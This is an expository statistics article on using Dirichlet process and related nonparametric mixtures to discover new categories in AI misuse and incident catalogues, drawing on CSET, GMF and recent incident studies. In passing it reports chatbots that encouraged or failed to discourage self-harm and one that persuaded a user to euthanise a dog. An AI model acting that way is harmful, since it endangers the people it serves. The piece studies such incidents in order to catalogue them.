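# Dirichlet process mixtures for cataloguing new kinds of AI misuse and failure

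## What a Dirichlet process mixture is, and why a safety catalogue might use one

A Dirichlet process mixture is a statistical model that sorts records into clusters without a preset number of clusters. Statisticians worked out its mathematics in the early 1970s, and researchers in bioinformatics, computer vision and language processing have since used it when they don't know how many groups their data contains. People who catalogue AI misuse and failure don't know how many kinds they will find either. They file incidents under a list of harms, and a fixed list has no place for a kind of misuse that nobody anticipated. A model that can add a cluster when records don't fit the existing ones seems like a natural remedy. Nobody appears to have published results from fitting one to reports of AI misuse, though, so the case for using it rests on theory, neighbouring applications and experience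 with simpler clustering methods.

### Where the existing lists run out

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses involving AI, hosts several classification schemes for the same incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) names two as the most prominent. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by the harm they did. The other, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), sorts them by technical cause.

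CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) divides harm into tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify (an injury, a financial loss, a wrecked car), and intangible harm, such as biased treatment or a violation of privacy. It includes an "Other" category because new types of harm keep emerging. The version Hoffmann and Frase built for the AI Incident Database is narrower. For intangible harm, its annotators look for detrimental content, differential treatment of people with a protected characteristic, and harm to rights, liberties or democratic norms. Psychological harm and privacy violations have no category of their own, although Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that both matter and say that future editions may add more categories.

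CSET's first edition included psychological harm as a category, and annotators applied it to 18 of about 100 incidents, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. The second edition dropped it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate the database's incidents on a scale derived from CSET's, restored it and added epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

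GMF has a different gap because it cannot analyse incidents in which a system did harm without any technical failing. As Paeth and colleagues point out, the AI Incident Database holds such incidents, including malicious deepfakes. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, built GMF from three connected sets of tags: the system's goal (such as face recognition), the methods behind it (such as a transformer neural network) and the technical reasons it failed (such as concept drift, where the data a system receives come to differ from its training data). Annotators can add new tags as they go, so the list is not strictly fixed, but a new failure tag must still name a technical cause. The most common labels on the database's *GMF* page are generalization failure, with 68 incidents, and unsafe exposure or access, with 47.

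Neither scheme fits deepfake pornography well. Hoffmann and Frase class it as misuse by users that damages reputations and causes psychological harm. The software did what its user wanted, so there is no failure to record under GMF, and CSET's version for the database has no category for either harm. An annotator could still file the case under detrimental content or a rights violation, but that label wouldn't distinguish it from a hateful post.

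Similar gaps appear when researchers apply an existing list to new material. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 child-related incidents and starts from harm categories written with adults in mind. Pilot coding found cases that these categories did not fully capture, mainly sexualization, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and over-reliance. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified responses to incidents rather than harms, and had to add four categories to an existing MIT list of risk mitigations. The subcategories they added accounted for 36.9% of the labels for the AI Incident Database. That share is high partly because the MIT list covers recommended safeguards, so it was unlikely to include responses such as lawsuits and denials.

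The usual remedy is to consult experts and revise the list. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) objects that such consultation takes a lot of resources and that the resulting taxonomies may not capture harms in time. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a technology-based taxonomy from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Continual revision, however, would break comparability over time. Automation helps with volume, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) says that the tracker uses language models because human review is becoming impractical. But a language model that sorts incidents into thirteen fixed categories does not add new ones.

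An "Other" category shows that the list is incomplete, but its count is the same whether it contains forty unrelated oddities or forty instances of one new scam. A Dirichlet process mixture can be used to look for clusters among the incidents in "Other" and in the rest of the catalogue at the same time.

### The Dirichlet process

Ferguson (1973), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, introduced the Dirichlet process so that Bayesian statisticians could express uncertainty about a whole probability distribution without first assuming its shape. Each draw from the process is itself a probability distribution. The process is specified by a base distribution, H, which is the average of all the draws, and a concentration, α, a positive number that controls how closely each draw follows H.

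Ferguson's definition works by cutting up the space of possible values. Divide it into any finite number of regions A₁, …, Aᵣ, and let G be a draw from the process. The probabilities that G gives to the regions then follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one:

(G(A₁), …, G(Aᵣ)) ~ Dirichlet(αH(A₁), …, αH(Aᵣ))

G(A) has mean H(A) and variance H(A)(1 − H(A))/(α + 1). If A holds half of the base distribution's probability, the standard deviation of G(A) is about 0.35 when α = 1 and 0.05 when α = 99. The larger α is, the closer the draws of G tend to be to H.

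A Dirichlet process is useful for sorting because every draw G from it is discrete (with probability one), even when H is continuous. All of G's probability sits on separate points, so samples from G will repeatedly land on the same points. Records that share a point form a cluster.

Sethuraman (1994), in *A Constructive Definition of Dirichlet Priors*, gave a recipe for building a draw, now known as stick-breaking. Start with a stick of length one. Break off a fraction v₁; its length, π₁, is the weight of the first cluster. Break a fraction v₂ off what remains, and carry on without end:

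vₖ ~ Beta(1, α), independently for each k

πₖ = vₖ(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₖ₋₁)

Beta(1, α) is a distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1 with mean 1/(1 + α). Each piece of stick also gets a location, θₖ, drawn independently from the base distribution. If the first three fractions are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the first three weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15, which leaves 0.15 of the stick for the remaining clusters. With α = 1, the weights average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With α = 9, they average 0.10, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and many more clusters get a noticeable share. The number of clusters is infinite in either case, but the records in any finite set will belong to only some of them.

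Sorting does not require anyone to know the weights. Blackwell and MacQueen (1973), in *Ferguson distributions via Polya urn schemes*, described the process one observation at a time, as draws from an urn whose contents change with each draw. The same scheme is now better known as the Chinese restaurant process, after a picture of customers who enter a restaurant with unlimited tables and tend to sit where others already sit. Suppose n records have arrived and cluster k holds nₖ of them. Then record n + 1

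- joins cluster k with probability nₖ/(α + n);
- opens a new cluster with probability α/(α + n).

*An elementary derivation of the Chinese restaurant process from Sethuraman's stick-breaking process* (Miller, 2018) proves directly, without measure theory, that stick-breaking leads to this rule. With α = 1, the rule might group six records as follows.

| Record | Clusters so far | Probabilities | What happens |
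|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | new 1 | opens A |
| 2 | A (1) | A 1/2, new 1/2 | joins A |
| 3 | A (2) | A 2/3, new 1/3 | opens B |
| 4 | A (2), B (1) | A 2/4, B 1/4, new 1/4 | joins A |
| 5 | A (3), B (1) | A 3/5, B 1/5, new 1/5 | joins B |
| 6 | A (3), B (2) | A 3/6, B 2/6, new 1/6 | opens C |

The probability of this arrangement is the product of the six steps, 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 1/5 × 1/6 = 1/360. All six records end up together with probability 1/6, and all six stay apart with probability 1/720. A new record is more likely to join a large cluster than a small one, and the chance that it starts a new cluster shrinks as the catalogue grows. With α = 1, that chance is 1 in 1,619 after 1,618 records, before taking the next record's content into account. The expected number of clusters therefore grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of records, though a related model,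 the Pitman–Yor process, allows faster growth.

### Exchangeability

The probability stays the same if the same six records arrive in a different order. If the lone record comes first, then the pair, then the three, the steps are 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 2/6, which is again 1/360. Records are exchangeable when every ordering of them has the same joint probability. This makes computation much easier, because an algorithm can treat any record as if it arrived last and choose its group again.

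Exchangeability also assumes that one fixed, unknown mix of kinds produced every record. This fits an incident database poorly, because misuse changes as tools change, and because the order and timing of entries depend on the people who enter them. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Twelve consecutive entries, numbers 1513 to 1524, all concern AI-generated media in Kosovo, though the events took place between August 2025 and May 2026. They appear together because Atherton saw reports about the country's election and went back through local coverage to collect earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such concentrations as measures of how often harm occurred. An exchangeable model has no way to represent that warning, so it would count the twelve as ordinary draws from the mix and raise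 the weight of whatever cluster they joined.

### From the process to the mixture

On its own, the Dirichlet process puts two records in the same cluster only if they share exactly the same value, and no two incident reports do. The mixture removes this obstacle. Charles Antoniak worked out its theory in 1974, and Carl Rasmussen's infinite Gaussian mixture model of 2000 made a practical version familiar in machine learning. The added part is the kernel, a probability distribution, usually Gaussian, that describes how the records within one cluster vary. The full model then has four steps:

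1. Stick-breaking with concentration α produces the cluster weights π₁, π₂, ….
2. For each cluster, the base distribution supplies a set of parameters θₖ.
3. For each record, the model picks a cluster, choosing cluster k with probability πₖ.
4. The kernel with that cluster's parameters generates the record.

In a catalogue of incidents, each record would typically be an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text as a point, so that similar texts lie close together. The parameters θₖ give the centre and spread of one cluster of points, and the base distribution describes where new clusters may appear and how wide they are likely to be.

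A record's content also affects which cluster it joins. The weight of an existing cluster is its size, nₖ, times the record's probability density under that cluster's kernel. The weight of a new cluster is α times the record's density averaged over the base distribution's parameters. If α = 1 and a cluster holds 400 scam reports, then for the first report of a new sort of fraud, a new cluster outweighs the existing one only if that average density is more than 400 times the density under the scam cluster. With embeddings hundreds of numbers long, ratios of that size are easy to reach in either direction, so the kernel and the base distribution influence whether a new kind of record gets its own cluster at least as much as α does.

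### Clusters and categories

A cluster is a group of records that the model puts together, while a category is a kind of misuse or failure that people have defined and can apply to new records. Clustering methods do not write these definitions. Hoffmann and Frase advise anyone who adapts their framework to specify, for instance, whether harm to physical health includes a scraped knee. Even with such definitions, people disagree about some incidents. Hoffmann and Frase reviewed one in which a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and they note that some people would call this a disappointment and others a harm.

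The Kosovo entries show that a cluster may not match a category of misuse. Atherton filed eleven of the twelve under political influence operations and the twelfth, a fake advertisement for a joint cure that impersonated a broadcaster and a journalist, under scams. A model that works from the text could easily group all twelve together, since they share a country and a vocabulary of places and parties. That cluster would reflect a real pattern in the text but not a kind of misuse, and adding "Kosovo" to a list of harms would not teach a safety team how to stop the next case.

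Small, tight groups are harder to categorize. The same batch contains two reports from Florida of scammers who used AI-generated images of a family's missing dog to request payment for a vet. The two reports would probably be very close together in any embedding. Whether they deserve their own category or are a variant of impersonation fraud depends on whether they call for a different response, and we can't determine that from the distance between the two texts.

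### What "unbounded" promises

The number of clusters in the model is unbounded, as descriptions of it often stress. But each new cluster must have a shape that the kernel allows and lie in the same space as the records, so the model cannot add a new way of describing records.

A Dirichlet process mixture fitted only to GMF's failure tags could open a new cluster for an unfamiliar combination of technical causes, as one would want. But malicious uses in which the system worked as intended would have no failure tags, so voice-cloning fraud, deepfake pornography and election fakes would all land in one blank cluster, recreating the "Other" category. An embedding of the full report carries far more information than a handful of tags, but the model still could not separate incidents by anything that the embedding leaves out or the report never mentioned. The choice of what counts as a record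 also limits the model. MIT warns that its severity scale rates incidents one at a time and so cannot capture harm that builds up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. More clusters would not help, because no single record contains that harm.

### Two tails

In a catalogue of harms, "rare" can describe a category that seldom turns up or an unusually severe harm within a category. The Dirichlet process bears only on the first meaning, through how category frequencies fall off from the few kinds of misuse that turn up constantly to the many that turn up once. The second meaning depends on how quickly the probability drops within a category as the size of the harm goes up.

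CSET's first edition recorded harm type and severity in separate fields. Annotators rated 46 of its roughly 100 incidents as negligible and 6 as severe, and an incident's harm type alone does not show how severe it was. In Atherton's groupings, the frequencies range from 27 scams to 5 cases of economic, employment and pricing harm, a modest spread that partly reflects what the editors chose to research. The money involved in the scams varies far more. A resident of Indore lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice, a pensioner-age victim in Ontario lost nearly $1 million, and scam networks linked to a single platform took in $75 million. The last figure covers many victims, so it is not strictly comparable with the others, but it is more than 30,000 times the smallest, and the count of 27 does not reflect that difference.

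The concentration and the stick-breaking weights describe the first tail, which is how much probability to reserve for kinds of misuse that have not yet appeared. They contain no information about how bad the next case of a familiar kind could be, so severity needs a separate model. Adding the amount of money lost to each record does not fix this if the kernel is Gaussian, because Gaussian probabilities fall so fast that a loss far above a cluster's usual range is practically impossible under the model.

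## Choosing what counts as one record and how to represent it

Before fitting a Dirichlet process mixture to misuse reports, an analyst has to decide what one record stands for and which numbers describe it.

### Articles, incidents, conversations, accounts

Public databases start from news reports and group them into incidents. In the AI Incident Database, 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes share incident number 3, according to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). The number of reports for an incident mostly reflects press attention.

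The same harm could give a mixture model 3 records, 12, 77 or about 4 million, depending on what counts as one record. These figures come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), in which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues looked for cases from 2025 where a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gathers news automatically and returned 77 matching entries, but only three cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general trends. Duplicates can arise because the monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so a later article about the same death can enter as a new event. The AI Incident Database returned 12 entries, but some covered so many people that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025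 instances. Using OpenAI's published rates and estimates of chatbot use, the researchers estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations.

In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) discuss how the AI Incident Database should handle repeated failures, such as a facial recognition system at a checkpoint that keeps misidentifying people. Filing every case separately would overwhelm the editors, so the paper proposes filing later cases as "variants", which are incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known one. It also proposes a separate tier of "issues" for harms that have yet to occur or come to light. A failed test case would probably go there. For clustering, it makes sense to keep one record per incident and store the number of variants with it. Otherwise, a single system with many variants could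 produce the largest cluster in the catalogue. Paeth and colleagues point out that ongoing incidents are harder to handle because nobody can say exactly where one ends.

AI companies sort conversations rather than news. A conversation is a natural record for finding out what people ask for, and Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its Claude models, groups conversations. But a fraudster who holds forty similar conversations creates forty records, and one who splits the job into innocent-looking requests may leave no suspicious record. Treating the account as the record solves both problems but mixes a person's unrelated activities. A campaign, meaning all the accounts that one group runs, is closest to what investigators act on. But someone must first link the accounts, so campaigns are a poor unit for early warning.

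### Twenty articles about one event

Suppose a hospital's chatbot leaks patient data and 20 outlets cover the story. The catalogue also holds 80 other records, each about a different event, and α = 1. If every article counts as a record, the next record joins the hospital cluster with probability 20/101, or about 20%, before anyone looks at its content. If one record stands for the whole event, the probability is 1/82, or about 1%.

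The extra weight does not help the cluster attract similar leaks. For example, in one coordinate of the embedding, the twenty articles might lie around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, because they repeat the same names and quotations. A report about a leak from a bank's chatbot at 2.6 is then six standard deviations away. With only one hospital record, the width of the cluster comes mainly from the base distribution. If that width is 0.5, the bank report is 1.2 standard deviations away. The model multiplies cluster size by density, so the hospital cluster's weight for the bank report is about 300,000 times smaller with twenty articles than with one. The twenty articles form a tight, convincing cluster about one hospital, and the bank leak ends up in a different cluster even though it is the same kind of failure.

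A Dirichlet process mixture is unsuitable for finding duplicate reports of the same event. *Flexible Models for Microclustering with Application to Entity Resolution* (2016) explains that such models assume clusters grow in proportion to the data. But the number of reports about one event stays small even as the database grows. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of methods for matching records that refer to the same thing, also concludes that a model favouring large clusters makes little sense for this task.

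Near-identical copies are easy to remove. *K2-V2* (2025) lowercased the training texts for its language model and used MinHash to compare compact signatures of their overlapping 13-grams (short runs of consecutive text). It kept one document from each group of near-duplicates, preferring curated and recent ones. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) used TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight. It grouped documents up to a distance of 0.1 and sampled one from each group.

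Such methods catch a wire story that twenty papers reprint, but not twenty journalists who write their own accounts. For those, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, offer a fuller procedure, which they used to combine three databases into 9,001 incidents:

1. Join records that share an AI Incident Database number or the web address of an article.
2. Drop automatically collected events in which no harm occurred or AI played no part.
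3. Propose groups of records dated within 45 days of each other whose titles and summaries have a TF-IDF similarity of at least 0.2.
4. Have a language model divide each group into separate incidents, without merging two that human editors had listed separately.
5. Check doubtful pairs, including the editors' own, one at a time. Two further runs review any pair judged to be the same incident, and the majority decides.

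Their instructions tell the language model to keep records separate when unsure, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. This matters especially for new kinds of misuse. The two missing-dog scams from Florida share a plot and most of their vocabulary, so careless deduplication would merge them and remove the only sign that the trick was spreading.

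### What an embedding captures and misses

Embeddings are good at capturing what a text is about, so they can place two reports on the same subject close together even if the wording differs. They are usually much worse at capturing details that take up little of the text. Two reports that differ only in whether the loss was $2,000 or $2 million will tend to lie close together. The cause of an incident is often such a detail too, because a long article may spend only one sentence on it.

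Suppose two articles describe a false story that a mayor took bribes. In the first, a chatbot invented the story while answering a question, and in the second, a rival used a chatbot to write it. The articles could share nearly all their words, but the coding rules of Allmendinger and colleagues put the first under false or misleading information and the second under malicious use. For fabricated political media, a single fake from an unknown source counts as false information until someone identifies a campaign or political group behind it, so one added sentence can change the category while barely changing the embedding.

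### Harm, method or failure

It helps to decide which aspect of an incident the clusters should reflect. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents and classified the harm separately from the failure behind it, with 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 "failure modes" in 4. Its list of failures, unlike that of the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme, includes what people do with a system that works properly. Malicious use was the most common failure mode, with 198 incidents, and hallucination (a system stating falsehoods as fact) had 56.

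The incidents below are typical of the combinations they describe. The method column is added for comparison.

| Incident | Harm category | Method | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters impersonate a company executive | Autonomy | Cloned voice | Malicious use |
| A fake video spreads a false story about a politician | Political and economic | Generated video | Malicious use |
| Someone makes pornographic images of a person without their knowledge | Psychological | Altered photograph | Malicious use |
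| A lawyer submits invented citations to a court | Human rights and civil liberties | Generated text | Hallucination, improper use |

Clustering by harm would separate the first three incidents, while clustering by failure would put them together. Clustering by method would suit a team that builds detectors for cloned voices. None of these groupings is correct for every purpose, but clustering by failure alone looks like a poor way to spot new misuse, because an unfamiliar scheme could easily go unnoticed among 198 cases of malicious use.

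One practical option is to have a language model write a short description of each aspect, then embed the descriptions separately and fit a mixture to each set. The descriptions will contain errors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared two language models using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models scored 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but only 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system, which often separates misuse from malfunction. Their coding rules require a word-for-word quotation to support each label, and the answer "unknown" when there is none.

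Li and colleagues instead assumed the worst case when a report didn't establish that harm had occurred, as with a chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down. This is defensible in a study of possible harms, but a mixture fitted to those labels could not separate assumed harms from documented ones.

### Why more dimensions can make clustering worse

Longer embeddings can hold more information, but the extra dimensions can make the clusters meaningless. *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model-based Clustering* (Chandra, Canale and Dunson, 2020) proves this for standard Gaussian mixtures when the number of records, n, is fixed and the number of dimensions, p, grows. In that limit, the posterior puts either all records in one cluster or each record in its own cluster, depending on the kernel and the base distribution and regardless of the true groups.

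*Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (Zhou, Gu and Dunson, 2026) gives an easier version with yes/no features. In its example, a fair coin decides every feature of every record, so there is really only one cluster. A common default gives each feature's probability of "yes" within a cluster a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Many of those probabilities are then close to 0 or 1, so two records from one cluster should agree on two thirds of their features. Actual pairs agree on only half, so each feature multiplies the odds in favour of separating the pair by about 1.06 on average. That comes to a factor of roughly 360 after 100 features and 6 trillion after 500. Zhou and colleagues prove that every record ends up in its own cluster as the number of features increases.

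Tags can cause the opposite error. If most tags are absent from most records, two unrelated incidents will agree on nearly every tag, and the same uniform distribution will make the model more likely to merge them.

Changing α does not help, because α enters the comparison once while every dimension adds another factor. Chandra and colleagues' general theorem compares two clusters, A and B, with the single cluster that results from merging them. Write m(A) for the probability density of the records in A, averaged over the base distribution. Everything turns on the ratio

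m(A) m(B) / m(A ∪ B)

As p grows, all the records end up in one cluster if this ratio goes to zero for every such pair, and each record ends up in its own cluster if the ratio goes to infinity. The clustering prior only has to give every possible grouping a nonzero probability, which the Dirichlet process does.

For Gaussian kernels, the theorem also requires two mild conditions on the data. First, the squared length of each record must grow no faster than p. Second, if Y is the data table, with one row per record, the smallest eigenvalue of YYᵀ/p must stay above zero, which roughly means that no record is close to a weighted sum of the others. The outcome then depends on the covariance matrix, which describes a cluster's width and orientation.

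If each cluster has its own covariance matrix, with the usual inverse-Wishart prior, all records end up in one cluster. In 768 dimensions, a covariance matrix has 295,296 free entries. Most of the values that the base distribution allows fit the records badly, so the density of the records, averaged over those values, falls with every added cluster. Chandra and colleagues attribute the single cluster to this automatic penalty on complexity.

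If all clusters share one covariance matrix, every record ends up alone. Averaging over the shared matrix shows why. It leaves a factor that depends only on the cluster sizes nₕ:

[∏ₕ (1 + nₕ/κ₀)]^((ν₀ + n − p)/2)

Here κ₀ sets how close together the cluster centres should lie, and ν₀ is the prior's degrees of freedom, which must stay a fixed proportion above p for the result to hold. The records' values enter through a second factor, whose influence on the comparison stays bounded as p grows. For two records with κ₀ = 1, the product in brackets is 2 × 2 = 4 if they are in separate clusters and 3 if they share one. With p = 768 and ν₀ = 2p, the first factor favours separation by (4/3)³⁸⁵, or about 10⁴⁸.

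### Clustering in fewer dimensions

The remedy that Chandra and colleagues propose is to cluster a short hidden description of each record. Their model, Lamb, treats the p observed numbers yᵢ as noisy measurements of d hidden numbers ηᵢ, where d is fixed and smaller than n:

yᵢ ~ N(Ληᵢ, Σ)

ηᵢ ~ ∑ₕ πₕ N(μₕ, Δₕ)

The matrix Λ maps the hidden numbers to the observed ones, and the model learns it together with the clusters. Additional dimensions now help, because they make the estimates of the same few hidden numbers more precise. Chandra and colleagues prove that, as p grows, the posterior approaches what it would be if the hidden numbers were known exactly. The proof assumes that the linear relationship is correct, that the noise is equal in all dimensions and that d is known.

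Chandra and colleagues tested Lamb on 531 cells of seven known types, each described by the activity of 7,666 genes. Lamb found 12 clusters and scored 0.977 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true groups and about 0 for chance. A simpler method scored 0.734. It applied principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then grouped the cells with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Most of Lamb's extra clusters were tiny, some of them single cells, and the researchers consider them negligible in practice. People cataloguing misuse could not ignore such clusters so easily, because a new kind of misuse also begins as one or two records.

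Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to yes/no data by placing a few hidden binary attributes between the clusters and the features. Their guarantee assumes that every combination of attributes occurs among the records. Ten attributes have 1,024 combinations, and an incident catalogue is unlikely to contain them all.

Many embeddings have 384 or 768 dimensions. The Gaussian results do not strictly cover a catalogue of 1,600 incidents embedded at that length, because the eigenvalue condition fails whenever there are more records than dimensions. They could apply to a few hundred incidents filed under "Other". Chandra and colleagues also suspect that the trouble starts well before the limit. They tried an ordinary Dirichlet process mixture on 2,000 simulated records with 1,000 or 2,500 dimensions, but gave up because of problems such as failure to converge, memory errors and extremely long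 running times. Fitting the model directly to raw embeddings is therefore risky, and reducing their dimension first is the sensible default.

Reducing the records' dimensions with PCA can hide the new kinds of misuse and failure that the catalogue is meant to find. If five of 1,600 records belong to a new kind of misuse and lie five standard deviations from the rest in one direction, they raise the variance in that direction by only about 8%, which does little to make PCA keep it. If PCA drops the direction, the five records will look like the rest when the mixture is fitted, and the model will assign a high probability to there being nothing new. A partial safeguard is to look separately at the records that the reduced description reproduces worst.

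### Records with several labels, and categories within categories

An ordinary mixture puts each record in one cluster, but some incidents need more than one label. When lawyers submitted invented citations, Li and colleagues recorded both hallucination and improper use, because the harm required a false output and a person who failed to check it.

The Indian buffet process, which Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2005, allows for this by letting each record have any number of features. Record i has each existing feature k with probability mₖ/i, where mₖ is the number of earlier records that have it. It also gets a number of new features drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α/i. With Li and colleagues' counts, the 500th incident would involve hallucination with probability 56/500 and improper use with probability 23/500.

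The process treats these as independent choices, so the two would occur together in only two or three of 499 incidents. Court cases routinely combine them, so a fitted model might add a third feature for invented citations. The basic version also uses α to set both the number of failure modes per incident and the total number. Li and colleagues' incidents have about 1.1 failure modes each, which suggests α = 1.1, but the model then predicts between seven and eight failure modes in total, and they found 14.

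Categories can also contain smaller categories. David Blei, Thomas Griffiths, Michael Jordan and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed the nested Chinese restaurant process for this in 2003. It assigns each record to a broad category by the usual rule, then to a subcategory by applying the same rule to the records already in that category. Li and colleagues assigned 802 harm labels, of which 178 fell under autonomy and 108 of those under impersonation or identity theft. If we treat each label as a record and set α = 1 at both levels, the next label goes to impersonation or identity theft with probability 178/803 × 108/179, or about 13%. The next label is also about eleven times as likely to start a new subcategory within the existing twelve categories as to start a thirteenth category.

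That seems a reasonable starting assumption for misuse, because much new misuse varies an old scheme. The missing-dog scam could become a branch of fraud rather than a new top-level category. But each branch can have only one parent. In Li and colleagues' data, deepfakes cause autonomy, political, psychological and financial harms, so a tree organised by harm would need a separately learned deepfake branch under each of the four.

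## Setting how fast categories may appear and estimating how many are still unseen

Choosing the concentration α amounts to forecasting how many clusters the catalogue will contain after 1,000 or 10,000 records.

### The growth that α implies

Under the Chinese restaurant process, record i opens a new cluster with probability α/(α + i − 1), however the earlier records fell into clusters. The expected number of clusters after n records is therefore a plain sum:

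E[Kₙ] = α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + n − 1)

Replacing the sum with the area under the curve α/(α + x) between 0 and n gives a handy approximation, where log is the natural logarithm:

E[Kₙ] ≈ α log(1 + n/α)

With α = 5, the exact sum gives 27.0 expected clusters at 1,000 records and 38.5 at 10,000. The approximation gives 26.5 and 38.0. The additional 9,000 records add fewer than twelve expected clusters, and each doubling of a large catalogue adds about α log 2, or 3.5.

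The actual number of clusters varies around this average. For a fixed α, whether one record opens a new cluster is independent of whether any other does, so the variances add, and the standard deviation at 1,000 records is about 4.6. Anything from 18 to 36 clusters would be unremarkable. These figures don't account for the records' content, which can push the fitted number well outside that range.

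### Faster growth with the Pitman–Yor process

Logarithmic growth is slow, and many natural collections, such as the words in a text, keep producing new types much faster. The Pitman–Yor process, named after the probabilists Jim Pitman and Marc Yor, allows for this with one extra parameter, the discount d, which lies between 0 and 1. If n records occupy k clusters and cluster j holds nⱼ of them, the next record

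- joins cluster j with probability (nⱼ − d)/(α + n);
- opens a new cluster with probability (α + dk)/(α + n).

This rule subtracts the discount d from the weight of every existing cluster and adds the total to the weight of the next new cluster. Setting d = 0 gives the Dirichlet process. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet, 2022) reviews the rule's consequences. It uses α for the discount and θ for the concentration, which is a common source of confusion.

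The expected growth follows from the second line of the rule. Each record raises the expected value of α + dk by a factor of 1 + d/(α + n), where n is the number of records before it. Multiplying these factors together gives

α + d E[Kₙ] = α × (1 + d/α) × (1 + d/(α + 1)) × … × (1 + d/(α + n − 1))

For large n, the product grows in proportion to n^d. With α = 5, the expected numbers of clusters are:

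| Records | d = 0 (Dirichlet process) | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 24 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 57 | 135 |
| 10,000 | 39 | 116 | 449 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 222 | 1,440 |

The discount also determines how quickly cluster probabilities fall. As Balocchi and colleagues explain, the probability of the jth most common cluster eventually falls in proportion to j^(−1/d), which is 1/j² when d = 0.5. Under the Dirichlet process it falls geometrically, so very rare kinds of misuse together have far less probability.

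A large d makes it harder for the second report of a new kind of misuse to join the first. Suppose the first report of the missing-dog scam has opened its own cluster in a catalogue of 1,000 records. With d = 0.5 and 135 clusters, the second report has a prior weight of 0.5 for joining the first and 72.5 for opening a new cluster, so the odds are 145 to 1 against joining. Under the Dirichlet process with α = 5, they are only 5 to 1. With d = 0.5, the similarity between the two reports therefore has to supply 29 times as much evidence before the model groups them.

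At 1,000 records, the process with d = 0.5 is expected to produce about 72 single-record clusters, compared with about 5 for the Dirichlet process. A team that reads every lone record might accept that, but one that waits for a cluster to reach two or three records before reacting could notice new misuse later with the larger d.

### When the number of kinds is finite

Under both processes, new kinds never run out. The main alternative is a mixture with a finite but unknown number of components, K. Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison showed in 2018 that it can be fitted with much the same algorithms. The model first draws K from a distribution over the whole numbers, and then draws K weights from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal some γ. If K were known and k components had already appeared, the next record would open a new cluster with probability

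γ(K − k)/(γK + n)

This is the Pitman–Yor rule with d = −γ and α = γK. The number of clusters therefore stops growing when the discount d is negative. It grows logarithmically when d is zero and as a power law when d is positive. With K = 30 and γ = 1, the expected number of clusters after n records is 30n/(n + 29), or about 23 at 100 records, 29 at 1,000 and 30 at 10,000.

Whether to assume a finite or unlimited number of kinds of misuse depends on how finely the catalogue divides them. There may well be a limited number of broad harms, such as injury, financial loss and damage to reputation. A final list of schemes for taking people's money is much less plausible, because fraudsters have a reason to invent new ones. The finite model has an advantage because a Dirichlet process mixture can overstate the number of groups even with unlimited data. But the finite model can also understate the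 chance of new kinds. If the fitted model puts nearly all its probability on K = 30 and 30 kinds have appeared, it leaves almost no probability for a thirty-first. A prior for K with a long upper tail reduces this risk.

### Choosing α and d

The number of clusters is easier to guess than α, so it makes sense to start with that number and work back to α. Suppose a team expects between 15 and 40 kinds among 1,600 incidents. The exact sum gives 15 clusters at α = 2.2 and 40 at α = 7.3. A gamma distribution with shape 9 and rate 2 has a mean of 4.5 and puts 95% of its probability between 2.1 and 7.9, which is close to that range of α. In 1995, Michael Escobar and Mike West published a simple way to update such a prior alongside the clusters. The usual prior for d is a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1.

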